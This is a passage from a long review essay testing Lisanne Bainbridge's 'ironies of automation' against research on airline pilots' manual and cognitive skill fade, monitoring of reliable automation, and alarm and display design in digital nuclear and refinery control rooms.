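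The main difficulty is that the two fleets flew different aircraft. Airbus designs its cockpits and controls to be as alike as possible, but the A340 is over four times as heavy as the A320 and comes in to land 17 knots faster. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues reply that both fleets must meet the same limits, and that a heavy aircraft may be steadier in gusts. This is reasonable for accuracy but less convincing for stick movements, where Haslbeck and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft.

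The study also did not compare more automation with less, because both aircraft are highly automated. Long-haul pilots get little practice mainly because they make few landings, which would be true even without an autopilot. The results are therefore better evidence for Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade than for how much of the disuse is due to automation. A 1995 experiment by Veillette comes closer to testing the effect of automation. As Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues describe it, airline pilots used to automated flight decks strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones.

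### Hand flying and keeping track

A 1971 experiment suggested that manual and cognitive skills fade at different rates. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but lost much more of their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations.

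In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether years of automation have the same effect on people who never stop flying. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but only two did so with it off. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

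To test manual skill, Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly by hand along a route that the computer supplied. The pilots did fairly well, with only three full-scale deviations from the localizer or glideslope in 64 chances on the approach. The researchers called the pilots' manual skills rusty but largely intact.

The pilots then had to navigate by VOR, a system of radio beacons that airliners used before they had flight computers. In another part of the session, the researchers gave them faulty instruments and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of the fault. The pilots had much more trouble with these tasks.

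| Task | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point where a missed approach must begin | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 |
| Checking a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 |
| Checking a faulty heading indicator against the others | 6 of 16 |

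Almost all the pilots could still work the radio equipment, so they had not forgotten which controls to use. But they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were or preparing for what came next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error.

In the hardest test, the researchers blocked the system that measures airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. A similar failure began the 2009 Air France accident. All 16 pilots quickly said that something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was. But they were slow to deal with it, and 15 flew at speeds low enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

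Manual skill generally lasts better than cognitive skill, but holding a speed by hand may be an exception. During the missed approach, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions, compared with two of 32 in the other. In Ebbatson's experiment, speed was also the measure most closely related to recent practice.

The comparison is also uneven, because most of the pilots did some hand flying but none practised navigating by radio beacon. They may have been worse at navigating because they practised it less, rather than because such skills fade faster. The 1971 experiment is stronger on this point, since its participants stopped using all their skills for the same length of time. Casner and colleagues also had no record of how well their pilots had once navigated, and no comparison group of pilots who still did it every day, so some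 of the errors may be ones that airline pilots have always made.

Casner and colleagues did find a sign that disuse was involved. Every couple of minutes they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time with full automation and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let it work unattended. That is plausible, but some pilots may simply be more distractible, and so both daydream on autopilot and make more mistakes without it. The study had 16 pilots, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

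*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a more recent American report on work that ended in September 2024, examined which cognitive skills suffer most when pilots stop flying. It compared three groups of eight pilots, one still current, one that had not flown for six to 12 months, and one that had not flown for one to two years. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more likely to deteriorate than predicting, planning and communicating. This only partly agrees with the 747 experiment, where several pilots failed to prepare for the next step. Knowledge of the automation itself, such as what the flight management system does and what its mode indications mean, was especially likely to fade. Pilots who have been away may therefore be worse at using the automation as well as at flying without it. However, the groups were very small, and the study tested time away from flying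 rather than the use of automation.

### An overview is not the same as the skill of forming one

Bainbridge discussed the operator's overview under the heading of cognitive skills, so the lack of an overview is easy to confuse with skill loss. Even a skilled operator can lack an overview, but forming one is also a skill, which could fade over years.

The pilots in the navigation test had been navigating for themselves since the start of the arrival, rather than taking over from a computer partway through, so on Bainbridge's account they should have had a good overview. Several lost track of the flight anyway. Casner explained the difficulty to Inside Science: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." The flight computer's map display had done much of this for the pilots for years.

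This complicates the idea that people get an overview by working on the task. Taking part seems to be necessary, but it may not be enough for someone who has lost the habit of asking where the aircraft is and what comes next. A pilot could fly well by hand without this habit, because the flight director and the map can show this information.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes a sudden takeover hard. Ebbatson's pilots had time to study the charts and weather, and the examiner froze the aircraft's position until they were used to flying on one engine. The results therefore show how practice helps pilots who are prepared to fly and begin with an overview of the situation, which an operator responding to an alarm might not have.

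### Why the results differ

Casner and colleagues found manual skill largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found it eroded. Much of the disagreement comes from how they defined an error. Casner's 747 experiment counted a deviation from the beams only when the needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot whose typical deviation doubled from 0.15 of a dot to 0.3 would have a perfect score on that test but look much worse in Haslbeck and Hoermann's Airbus study. Both findings can be true if pilots become less precise long before they are unable to control the aircraft.

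That would support a moderate version of Bainbridge's claim. The finer measurements fit her prediction that skills become less refined, but the 747 pilots did not fly like beginners, even though they were out of practice at flying on raw data.

The choice of pilots matters too. The 16 American pilots in the 747 experiment were volunteers, and Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for tests of manual flying tend to be good at it. In their own study, the airline scheduled nearly all its pilots for the simulator as part of their normal duties. The 747 pilots were also very experienced, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, and all reported considerable early training on raw data.

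The conflict over long-haul crews is harder to resolve. Gillen compared 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft with 18 pilots of smaller ones and found no significant difference in their grades. With a five-point scale and two small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. He also notes that the pilots of large aircraft had spent more time on older types. They may have started with more skill and lost more of it, while the pilots of smaller aircraft stayed in practice by landing more often. He did not test this explanation, but it would account for the similar grades.

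### The generation after the manual pilots

If Bainbridge was right to worry about later generations of operators, pilots who trained for glass cockpits from the start should cope less well without automation than earlier pilots.

The reassuring findings about manual skill come largely from the earlier generation of pilots. The 747 pilots had almost 18,000 flying hours each, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which leaves nearly 5,000 hours in aircraft without one. Casner and colleagues found that manual skills last if pilots learn them well at first, but cautioned that their results might not hold if future training put less emphasis on basic flying.

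The effect of replacing older pilots with younger ones depends on how long manual skill lasts. If good early training protects it for decades, as the 747 experiment suggests, the older pilots' retirement would be a serious loss. If it depends mainly on the past month's flying, as Ebbatson found, older pilots who stopped practising would already have lost their advantage, and younger pilots could match the rest by flying by hand as often.

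The Airbus study comes closest to comparing generations of pilots. The short-haul captains had left flight school about 12 years before the short-haul first officers, but pilots in both groups landed about 16 times a month. Rank and age had only minor effects on precision. The first officers were about 30 years old and had spent some 70 percent of their flying hours on the A320, so time in a glass cockpit had not obviously harmed them. But the captains did not belong to a generation that flew mainly by hand either. The tests took place in 2011 and 2013, so the average captain had left flight school in the mid-1990s, when glass cockpits were already common.

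Gillen's sample was better suited to comparing generations of pilots. Nearly half had spent two years or less on aircraft without glass cockpits, while a fifth had spent more than ten. However, his article gives the grades by size of aircraft and not by this experience. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) cites research suggesting that pilots who have done a lot of hand flying in light aircraft often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits. That fits Bainbridge's prediction, but it shows the value of early practice rather than a decline from one generation to the next.

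Recent surveys and reports show that the industry is worried about pilots' manual flying skills. The US regulators' 2013 review had already found weaknesses in them. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an International Civil Aviation Organization working group found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, which the consultant Sunjoo Advani presented late that year. Some respondents said that less experienced pilots practised manual flying less than senior pilots, and that pilots avoided it because they feared the airline's flight-data monitoring would flag their mistakes.

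Thirty percent of those who answered admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand, so the survey is better evidence of concern than of lost skill. Advani also presented flight data showing that at one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 percent of pilots began using a lot of rudder, often back and forth, after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Advani had also seen pilots cause oscillations themselves, and a senior examiner struggle to fly straight and level in a backup control mode. Bainbridge predicted this kind of oscillation in 1983. But the data do not show whether younger pilots do it more, or whether pilots did it less 30 years ago.

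None of this tests the prediction about generations well. A fair test would compare pilots who spent years on airliners without flight computers with pilots who trained for glass cockpits from the beginning, and both groups would need to have flown by hand equally often in recent months. Otherwise, the younger pilots might do worse only because they practise less. If both groups controlled the aircraft and diagnosed the fault equally well during an unexpected failure, the result would count against Bainbridge's prediction. The comparison gets harder every year as the pilots who learned on the older aircraft retire.

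To test her more general claim about disuse, researchers would need a different experiment, assessing the same pilots before they move from short-haul to long-haul flying and again a year or two later. If the pilots' control movements were still as small and well timed after a year of two or three landings a month, she would be wrong about manual skill. If they also kept track of their position and cross-checked a doubtful instrument as reliably as before, she would be wrong about cognitive skill too.

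## Can people notice when reliable automation fails?

An operator's skill at taking over is useful only once someone notices that the automation has failed. Bainbridge thought operators were badly placed to notice, and called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities. Taken literally, that is wrong, because in the fuel leak that Norman described, the second officer noticed the falling tank level while the autopilot was correcting for it without alerting the crew. The practical question is how often people miss such abnormalities, and why.

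Bainbridge gave three reasons why operators may miss a failure, but did not say how they were related. Attention declines during a long, uneventful watch. Operators stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. They may also fail to recognise a fault because they don't know how the equipment should behave. Only the decline in attention, which she took from Mackworth's experiments, supports her claim that such monitoring is "impossible". The three problems also need different remedies. Shorter watches, for example, may help a tired operator but not one who doesn't know what the display should show.

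Bainbridge also conceded that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be just as poor as operators of automated systems at noticing changes in others. If so, people monitored some variables badly even before automation. Automation leaves them with fewer variables they have any reason to watch.

### Expecting the machine to work

Researchers call it "complacency" when people check a machine too little because it seems dependable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking (a steering task) and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The participants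 had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of the failures than those with changing reliability. This was true even though some of them had a routine with constantly low reliability, so predictability may have mattered as much as reliability.

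People detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. If people missed failures simply because their attention wore out, this group should have done badly, since it had the dullest job. Detection was worse when people had other work to do and thought the automation could run without them.

Checking reliable automation infrequently can be a sensible use of time. In an invented example, an automatic system fails once in 1,000 hours, and a gauge shows the fault for two minutes before it does damage. An operator who checks the gauge every minute will always catch the fault, but must check 60,000 times per failure. One who checks every ten minutes needs only 6,000 checks but misses four failures out of five. The second operator may be alert and doing useful work between checks.

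Bainbridge had already considered making failures more frequent to keep people alert. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Results from Parasuraman and his colleagues suggest that varying the automation's reliability would help people detect failures, but her objection still applies.

The experiment is limited as a test of rare failures because the researchers needed malfunctions far more often than a power station has them in order to vary reliability every ten minutes. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, point out that researchers rarely study automation that almost never fails, although people will rely on it where the stakes are high. Operators of such systems probably expect failure even less than the participants in 1993 did, so the laboratory results may overestimate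 how well those operators would notice one.

### A quarter of the callouts

The sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots Casner tested on hand flying and navigation also did a monitoring task in the same simulator. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other watches and makes set callouts as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. Airlines adopted this division of roles after a 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades, in which a burned-out light bulb so absorbed the crew that they did not notice the aircraft descending.

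In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) gave each pilot nine callouts to make, spread over three flight segments averaging 16.5 minutes. The pilots missed 35 (25 percent) of the 142 callouts that the researchers recorded. Only one pilot made all nine.

The pilots' performance did not decline significantly between the first callout of a segment and the third. In laboratory studies, most of the decline appears within the first 15 minutes, so some should have appeared here. But in 22 percent of the spot checks the pilots were talking to someone or operating equipment, so they rarely watched without interruption for more than a few minutes. Their attention had little time to decline, though it might during hours of cruising over an ocean at night.

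The interruptions also caused pilots to miss callouts. Pilots made 82 percent of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those that came due while they were busy with something else. Their thoughts wandered too. When the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, 36 percent of the answers had nothing to do with the flight.

Mind wandering did not always do harm. On the arrival, where assigned altitudes follow one another without a break, pilots made 91 percent of callouts when they next reported thinking about the flight and 68 percent when they reported thinking about something else. On the approach, they daydreamed mostly while waiting for the controller's next instruction, and they made 12 of the 13 callouts that preceded a report of off-task thoughts. Pilots were distracted, daydreaming or both in 23 of the 35 misses, and the other 12 remain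 unexplained.

Monitoring pilots daydreamed about as much when their colleague flew by hand as when the colleague used full automation. With the automation on, pilots reported off-task thoughts 41 percent of the time when monitoring and 21 percent when flying, although the two roles then looked much alike from the outside. The difficulty therefore seems to come from monitoring itself, whether a person or a machine is doing the work, and automation matters because it gives more people that job.

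However, missing a callout is different from missing a failure, because the aircraft was working correctly and the pilots knew the callouts were coming. They might have missed more faults than callouts if the faults were unexpected, or fewer if the faults were conspicuous. The other pilot had also been told not to volunteer help, which a real colleague would do. But a colleague may add less protection than one would hope. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that both pilots shifted their attention in the same way once the autopilot was on, so they could overlook the same instrument.

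The pilots made three-quarters of their callouts, so the title "Vigilance impossible" is too strong. UC Santa Barbara's announcement, *Mission Impossible?*, goes further and suggests that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, however carefully employers select or train them. Casner and Schooler, however, thought pilots might learn to let their minds wander only at safe moments.

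Psychologists also disagree about what happens during a long watch. Some think monitoring is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Others think people learn how seldom anything happens and turn their attention to something more rewarding. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, defend the first account and accuse its critics of ignoring important findings from 70 years of research. The 747 pilots fit the second account better, because their minds wandered from the start of each segment, as one would expect if they already knew how seldom they would be needed. If that account is right, decline over time and low expectation of failure are more closely related than they seem.

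### Looking at the wrong mode

In *What's it doing now?* (2000), Randy Mumaw of Boeing asked whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they don't know enough about how the automation behaves. The paper described an experiment to find out, and Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens published the experiment in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a simulated 747-400 on the roughly one-hour route from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. The researchers put false mode indications on the display and set up situations in which the automation would not do what the pilot wanted.

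In one of these, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would hold its altitude even when it was time to descend. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had not.

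Better scanning could therefore have helped at most seven of the 16. The nine who looked may have read the indication without taking it in, or may not have known what that mode would do. Eye tracking can't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers also questioned the pilots about the modes and found gaps in their understanding. The false indications are harder to interpret, because a pilot who sees an odd label while the aircraft flies normally has some reason to ignore it.

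This is the clearest evidence that not knowing what is correct is a separate problem from not paying attention. It involves modes, which are unusually hard to understand, and automation that was working as designed. But an operator watching a batch process would be in a similar position, because the right temperature changes from minute to minute.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested ecological displays as a remedy, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator (*Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*). These displays show the physical relationships that a process must obey, while ordinary "mimic" displays show a diagram of the equipment with its readings. Operators monitored for unanticipated events markedly better with the ecological displays, but did no better on other kinds of task. In Bainbridge's example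 of a leaking tank, such a display might compare the water going in with the water coming out, and the two would no longer balance even while the level looked normal.

### Operators who go looking

The main objection to the vigilance research is that almost nobody works as Mackworth's observers did, with one display, one kind of signal and nothing else to do. Operators talk to colleagues, carry out tests, follow up small oddities and decide for themselves what to look at next.

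For a 1996 study, Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal running. One control room relied almost entirely on fixed analogue instruments and the other was slightly more computerised. In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, Roth concluded that monitoring there was more like problem solving than a vigilance task. The operators found ways to suppress meaningless changes, make important information stand out and get information that the equipment was not designed to give. For instance, an operator filling a tank might set a temporary alarm just below the target level instead of checking the gauge every few minutes.

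This might have been a habit of older control rooms. To check, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room at a plant with more automation than the first two. The operators used many of the same strategies, though they generally had to carry them out differently. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a report on the same plant, adds that operators regulated their workload to keep it manageable.

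These studies refute the view that operators watch passively, and with it the idea that a half-hour limit from radar experiments applies directly to a control room. The researchers observed normal operation, so they could describe operators' good habits but not measure how many failures the operators would have caught.

The habits of active monitoring also depend on knowing what to look for. An operator who has set an alarm on one tank and is watching a troublesome pump is well prepared for trouble with either, but no better prepared for a fault nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's sentence was about unlikely abnormalities, where active monitoring is weakest.

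Operators also need tasks to keep them monitoring actively. Jensen (2015), in *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, found that activity helped nuclear operators stay alert on the night shift. Automation that removed most of their tasks could therefore make it harder for them to stay alert. People also don't always use free time to think ahead. Casner and Schooler's earlier article, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), notes that flight instructors hope pilots will do so, but that some pilots in experiments with highly automated aircraft did not know where they were.

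### Impossible, or only unreliable?

In the 747 pilots' other tests, how well they did depended heavily on the failure. All 16 noticed the false airspeed readings, but when a single instrument was faulty, about a third did not check it properly. The pilots were flying during those tests, not just monitoring, which probably helped them. Even so, it is clearly not "impossible" for people to notice a gross failure in something they are using.

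Operators are better described as "unreliable" at noticing a failure that is visible but unexpected, particularly when they have other work. The 1993 experiment supports this directly, and the missed callouts support it indirectly. We still don't know how unreliable people are at noticing failures that happen once in several years, because an experimenter would have to wait years for each result.

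For some failures, though, "impossible" is close to the truth. An operator can't detect the leak in Bainbridge's tank by watching the level, because the controller keeps the level normal. Tan and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which automation becomes less reliable without any sign that its state has changed, and the operator has to infer the change from occasional errors.

Suppose an automatic inspection system's error rate rises from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 100. A person with perfect attention who checks 50 decisions an hour would find a mistake about every 20 hours before the change and about every two hours after it. The first mistake after the change is weak evidence, since the person would have found one eventually anyway. It might take most of a shift to be reasonably sure that the system had got worse. More rest or motivation would not shorten that time,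 because it is limited by the amount of evidence.

### Checking a better decision-maker

Bainbridge also said that an operator has "an impossible task" when checking a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does. None of the experiments on attention tests this separate claim, because in all of them a correct answer was available to anyone who looked and understood: a malfunction had occurred, an altitude was coming up, or a mode was wrong.

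A computer might redistribute power among 40 furnaces every second, based on the price of electricity, the state of each furnace and the orders due that day. Even an operator who never looked away and knew every rule could not repeat the calculation before the next one began. More breaks, practice with failures and better scanning would therefore not enable the operator to tell whether the computer had followed its rules.

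Bainbridge's argument has a limit, which she allowed for, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A school timetable may take days to make, but anyone can see in a few minutes whether it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. An air traffic controller can likewise judge whether a computer's proposed turn will keep two aircraft apart, even without knowing how the computer chose it.

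Such a check does not show that the decision was the best one, or that the computer reached it correctly. People can do the job if an acceptable answer is good enough and they have time, but not if the plant needs the computer because nobody there can tell a good answer from a bad one. A second computer might check the first quickly enough, but someone would still have to decide which to believe when the two disagreed.

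## What digital control rooms changed for operators

To check a computer's decisions, an operator first has to find the readings that would show whether they were good. In an older nuclear control room, every gauge, switch and alarm had a fixed place on a long panel, and operators walked along it to read the instruments. The screens in a digital control room can supply far more data than the old panels, but most of it is out of sight at any moment.

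Owners of existing plants have often moved from panels to screens piece by piece. O'Hara and Stubler, in *Human Factors Considerations in Control Room Modernization*, call the result a hybrid because it mixes old analogue instruments with new digital ones.

Bainbridge wrote when screens were becoming common, and enthusiasm for them was so great that it seemed "rather mean to point out that there are difficulties in practice". She argued that operators should not have to page between displays to gather the information for one decision, and that a display ideal for normal running may hide the start of a fault. She warned that operators who are highly practised with computer displays may have major problems if those displays disappear in an emergency, and that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people rather than help them.

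### Looking for the right display

To confirm a suspected water leak from one system into another, an operator needs the levels in two tanks, the flow between them and the position of a valve. On a fixed panel, this takes a glance or a short walk. On screens, the four readings may be on four different pages, because designers usually arrange displays by plant system and many tasks involve several systems. An operator with two screens has to remember two of the readings while looking up the others.

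John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory and his colleagues studied this extra work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In their 2002 NRC report, *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, they describe how finding and arranging displays takes attention away from the plant, and how busy operators therefore avoid it and make do with whatever is already on the screen. These operators may miss something important on a page they never opened.

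O'Hara and colleagues saw the same reluctance when operators were not busy, and suggested that the displays were too complicated or that operators lacked the skills to use them. Operators often told them that training in these skills was poor or absent. According to interviews published by the NRC, operators at one plant with more than 1,100 displays had special training in using the light pen and keyboard, but learned most of their other display skills while learning to run the plant's systems.

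Emilie Roth and O'Hara studied this in practice at Beznau, a Swiss nuclear power station with two reactors from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Its owner kept the old panels and added computer-based alarms, emergency procedures and graphic displays. Between July and September 1997, five crews of four to six people trained with the new equipment on a full-scope simulator in Pennsylvania. The researchers watched each crew deal with four simulated accidents and then interviewed the operators. They reported the results in the NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002).

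The simulated control room had ten screens. At the start of a session, operators filled their screens with trend displays, which graph temperatures, pressures and levels over time. One screen could show up to 32 measurements. Once the accident began, operators rarely opened other displays. They knew where to find them, but reaching the right graph could take four or five clicks, which they said was too long in an emergency. The plant's owner was already creating icons that would open a suitable set of graphs with one click.

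The operators used the flexible displays as they had used the old fixed panel. O'Hara and colleagues found this habit in other industries too, and reported that operators in hybrid control rooms often returned to the old instruments when a situation became difficult. The number of screens therefore matters a great deal, but designers often choose it before they know what operators will need to see at one time. O'Hara and colleagues recommended more screens, displays that combine the readings for a task, and shared displays that the whole crew can see.

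This evidence supports Bainbridge's warning about paging and her doubt that operators short of time could choose among many displays. Larger and cheaper screens have probably eased the shortage of space since the 1990s, but designers must still decide in advance what an operator will want to see during a fault nobody foresaw.

The problem's effect on safety is less clear. O'Hara and colleagues asked a team of specialists to judge an imaginary conversion from panels to screens, and the team found it likely to be "potentially safety significant". But one "likely" answer to any of seven questions was enough for that verdict, so the verdict is a reason to examine such designs carefully but does not measure accidents. Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, write that most methods for estimating human error in these plants date from the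 era of analogue controls, when operators did not have to move between displays.

### What the graphs added

The trend displays were the clearest improvement at Beznau, where all the crews called them their most valuable displays in both normal running and emergencies. By then operators had used the graphic displays for several years, and managers said the operators noticed deviations sooner and would protest loudly if anyone took the displays away.

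A graph can reveal a fault that a single number would not, so screens can reduce the problem of hidden failure, but they don't remove it. Suppose a tank is leaking and an automatic controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve further and further. A graph of the level would stay flat, but a graph of the valve's position would climb. An operator would have some warning, but only if he or she had chosen to plot the valve as well as the level.

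One crew at Beznau made a display that the designers had not thought of. The operators wanted to compare the reactor coolant's average temperature with its target, but the lines on the graph were too thin to see from across the room. They enlarged the graph and filled in the areas under the lines, one red and the other blue, so that anyone could see the gap and whether it was growing. Bainbridge had ended her discussion of screens by suggesting that operators might find their work more interesting if they could design their own displays.

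### Alarm floods

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. More than four hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept entering a vessel and could not leave. In its investigation report, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to deal with them, at an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

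Floods like this happen because one fault can disturb many measurements, each with its own alarm. If a pump stops, the flow falls, the pressure drops, the level rises in one tank and falls in the next, and a backup pump may start. Each of these changes may set off an alarm, and every alarm is correct. The operator needs to know that the pump stopped, but later alarms may already have pushed that message off the screen.

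The displays at Milford Haven made the cause harder to find. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the lack of process overviews on the screens among the failings. An overview comparing the liquid entering and leaving each vessel could have exposed the shut valve even though the valve's own indicator was wrong. The accident is good evidence for Bainbridge's warnings about alarms and about displays that hide faults.

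The operators also had problems that no display could have fixed. HSE blames poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had assessed properly, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Alarm floods also predate screens, since Three Mile Island had one with fixed panels. But screens removed a cue that operators had relied on. An experienced operator can recognise a panel alarm by where it lights up, but usually has to read an alarm on a screen.

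### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are a different problem from alarm floods, and even a very accurate detector can produce them. Suppose a computer checks a pump regularly, and a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The alarm detects 99 percent of faults and sounds falsely in 1 percent of normal checks.

In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off falsely in 1 percent of the 99,900 normal checks, or 999 times. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, are real. The table shows the effects of different improvements to the detector.

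| Detector (invented figures) | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
| Detects every fault | 100 | 999 | 9% | 0 |
| False alarms in 0.1% of normal checks | 99 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% | 2 |

Detecting every fault hardly helps, because nearly all the false alarms come from normal checks, which are far more common. Requiring two detectors to agree helps a great deal but misses one more fault. This calculation assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently, so the improvement will be smaller if vibration from a nearby machine can fool both.

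An operator who responds slowly to the original alarm is therefore not being careless, since ten of every eleven alarms are false. The staff at Marshall faced a similar problem with their leak alarms. As faults become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, so a more reliable plant needs a more accurate alarm to keep the same share of real ones. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events and saw that large alarm systems had their own problems, but she did not discuss this one.

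### Does filtering alarms help?

Bainbridge wanted some analysis of alarms before they reached the operator. By the late 1990s, computers could remove "nuisance" alarms, which mean little in the plant's current state, and redundant ones, which repeat what another alarm implies. The Halden Reactor Project tested both kinds of filtering for the NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000).

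Six crews of two professional operators each handled 16 simulated disturbances, using eight alarm arrangements in both an easier and a harder scenario. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about half, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about three-quarters. The researchers measured the plant's behavior and the crews' task performance, situation awareness and workload.

Filtering made little difference to any of these measures. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively under all the arrangements. The operators still preferred the most filtering and did not identify any important information that it had removed. They also wanted a way to look up the hidden alarms on another display, for example to confirm what had happened.

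The researchers thought the crews did equally well because all the alarm systems were good and the operators changed how they gathered information to suit each one. The experiment deliberately included no bad designs, so it does not show that filtering would have been useless at Milford Haven. With only six crews, it could also have missed a moderate benefit. But even cutting Milford Haven's alarms by three-quarters would have left about 69 in the last 11 minutes, or one every ten seconds.

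At Beznau, the new alarm system grouped about 6,000 possible messages into 254 windows above the panel. Each window showed only the most important active message for its part of the plant, and operators could look up the rest on a screen. Operators liked the fewer alarms and more precise messages, but they still thought there were too many alarms. They complained of alarms for things they expected, such as a message that valves they had just opened were open. In an emergency, most operators at the panel had no time to look up the hidden messages.

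The most useful alarms alerted operators when an expected event did not happen. For example, several safety systems should start automatically after a reactor shuts down, and the new alarms indicated if one did not. This is close to Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

During normal running, Beznau's operators used a different alarm display, a chronological list that covered more of the plant's equipment. It helped them spot small problems early, but they abandoned it as soon as a major fault filled it with messages. This fits Bainbridge's warning that a display can suit normal conditions and fail in abnormal ones. The plant therefore kept both displays, which gave operators another system to learn.

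### Procedures on a screen

When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the crew follows a written emergency procedure. If the procedure is on paper, the shift supervisor reads a step, such as checking that a pressure is above some value. An operator at the panel finds the gauge and calls out the reading, and the supervisor decides what to do next. At Beznau, the computer now displayed the readings, checked whether each step's conditions were met and suggested the next step. The supervisor still decided whether to go on, and operators still worked the equipment by hand.

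Supervisors found this faster and easier, and believed they made fewer mistakes. Speed matters in some accidents. If a steam generator tube bursts, for example, the crew should equalise the pressure on the two sides within 20 minutes, and the plant's managers wanted crews to finish the first procedure in ten.

The control room also became quieter because nobody needed to call out readings anymore. Those calls had kept everyone informed of which step the supervisor had reached. Most panel operators thought they understood the plant better, because they could watch it without constant interruptions. A few found it harder to follow what the supervisor was doing. One supervisor had to repeat some instructions because the operators were not listening.

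In one exercise, a steam pipe broke outside the reactor's containment building. The operators saw an alarm, closed the main steam valves and stopped the leak, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time the supervisor reached the step that checked for a broken pipe, the readings were normal again, and the supervisor did not learn of the break during the exercise. The shift engineer, who had been out of the room at the time, found out from the alarm history.

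Bainbridge did not describe this kind of hidden failure, in which the supervisor's colleagues hid the fault by correcting it. It resembles the silent autopilot that Norman compared with a first officer who talks. Operators using paper procedures had to speak to each other, and the computer removed that need. Bainbridge mentions teams only briefly and does not consider that a display might help each member of a crew while making it harder for them to work together.

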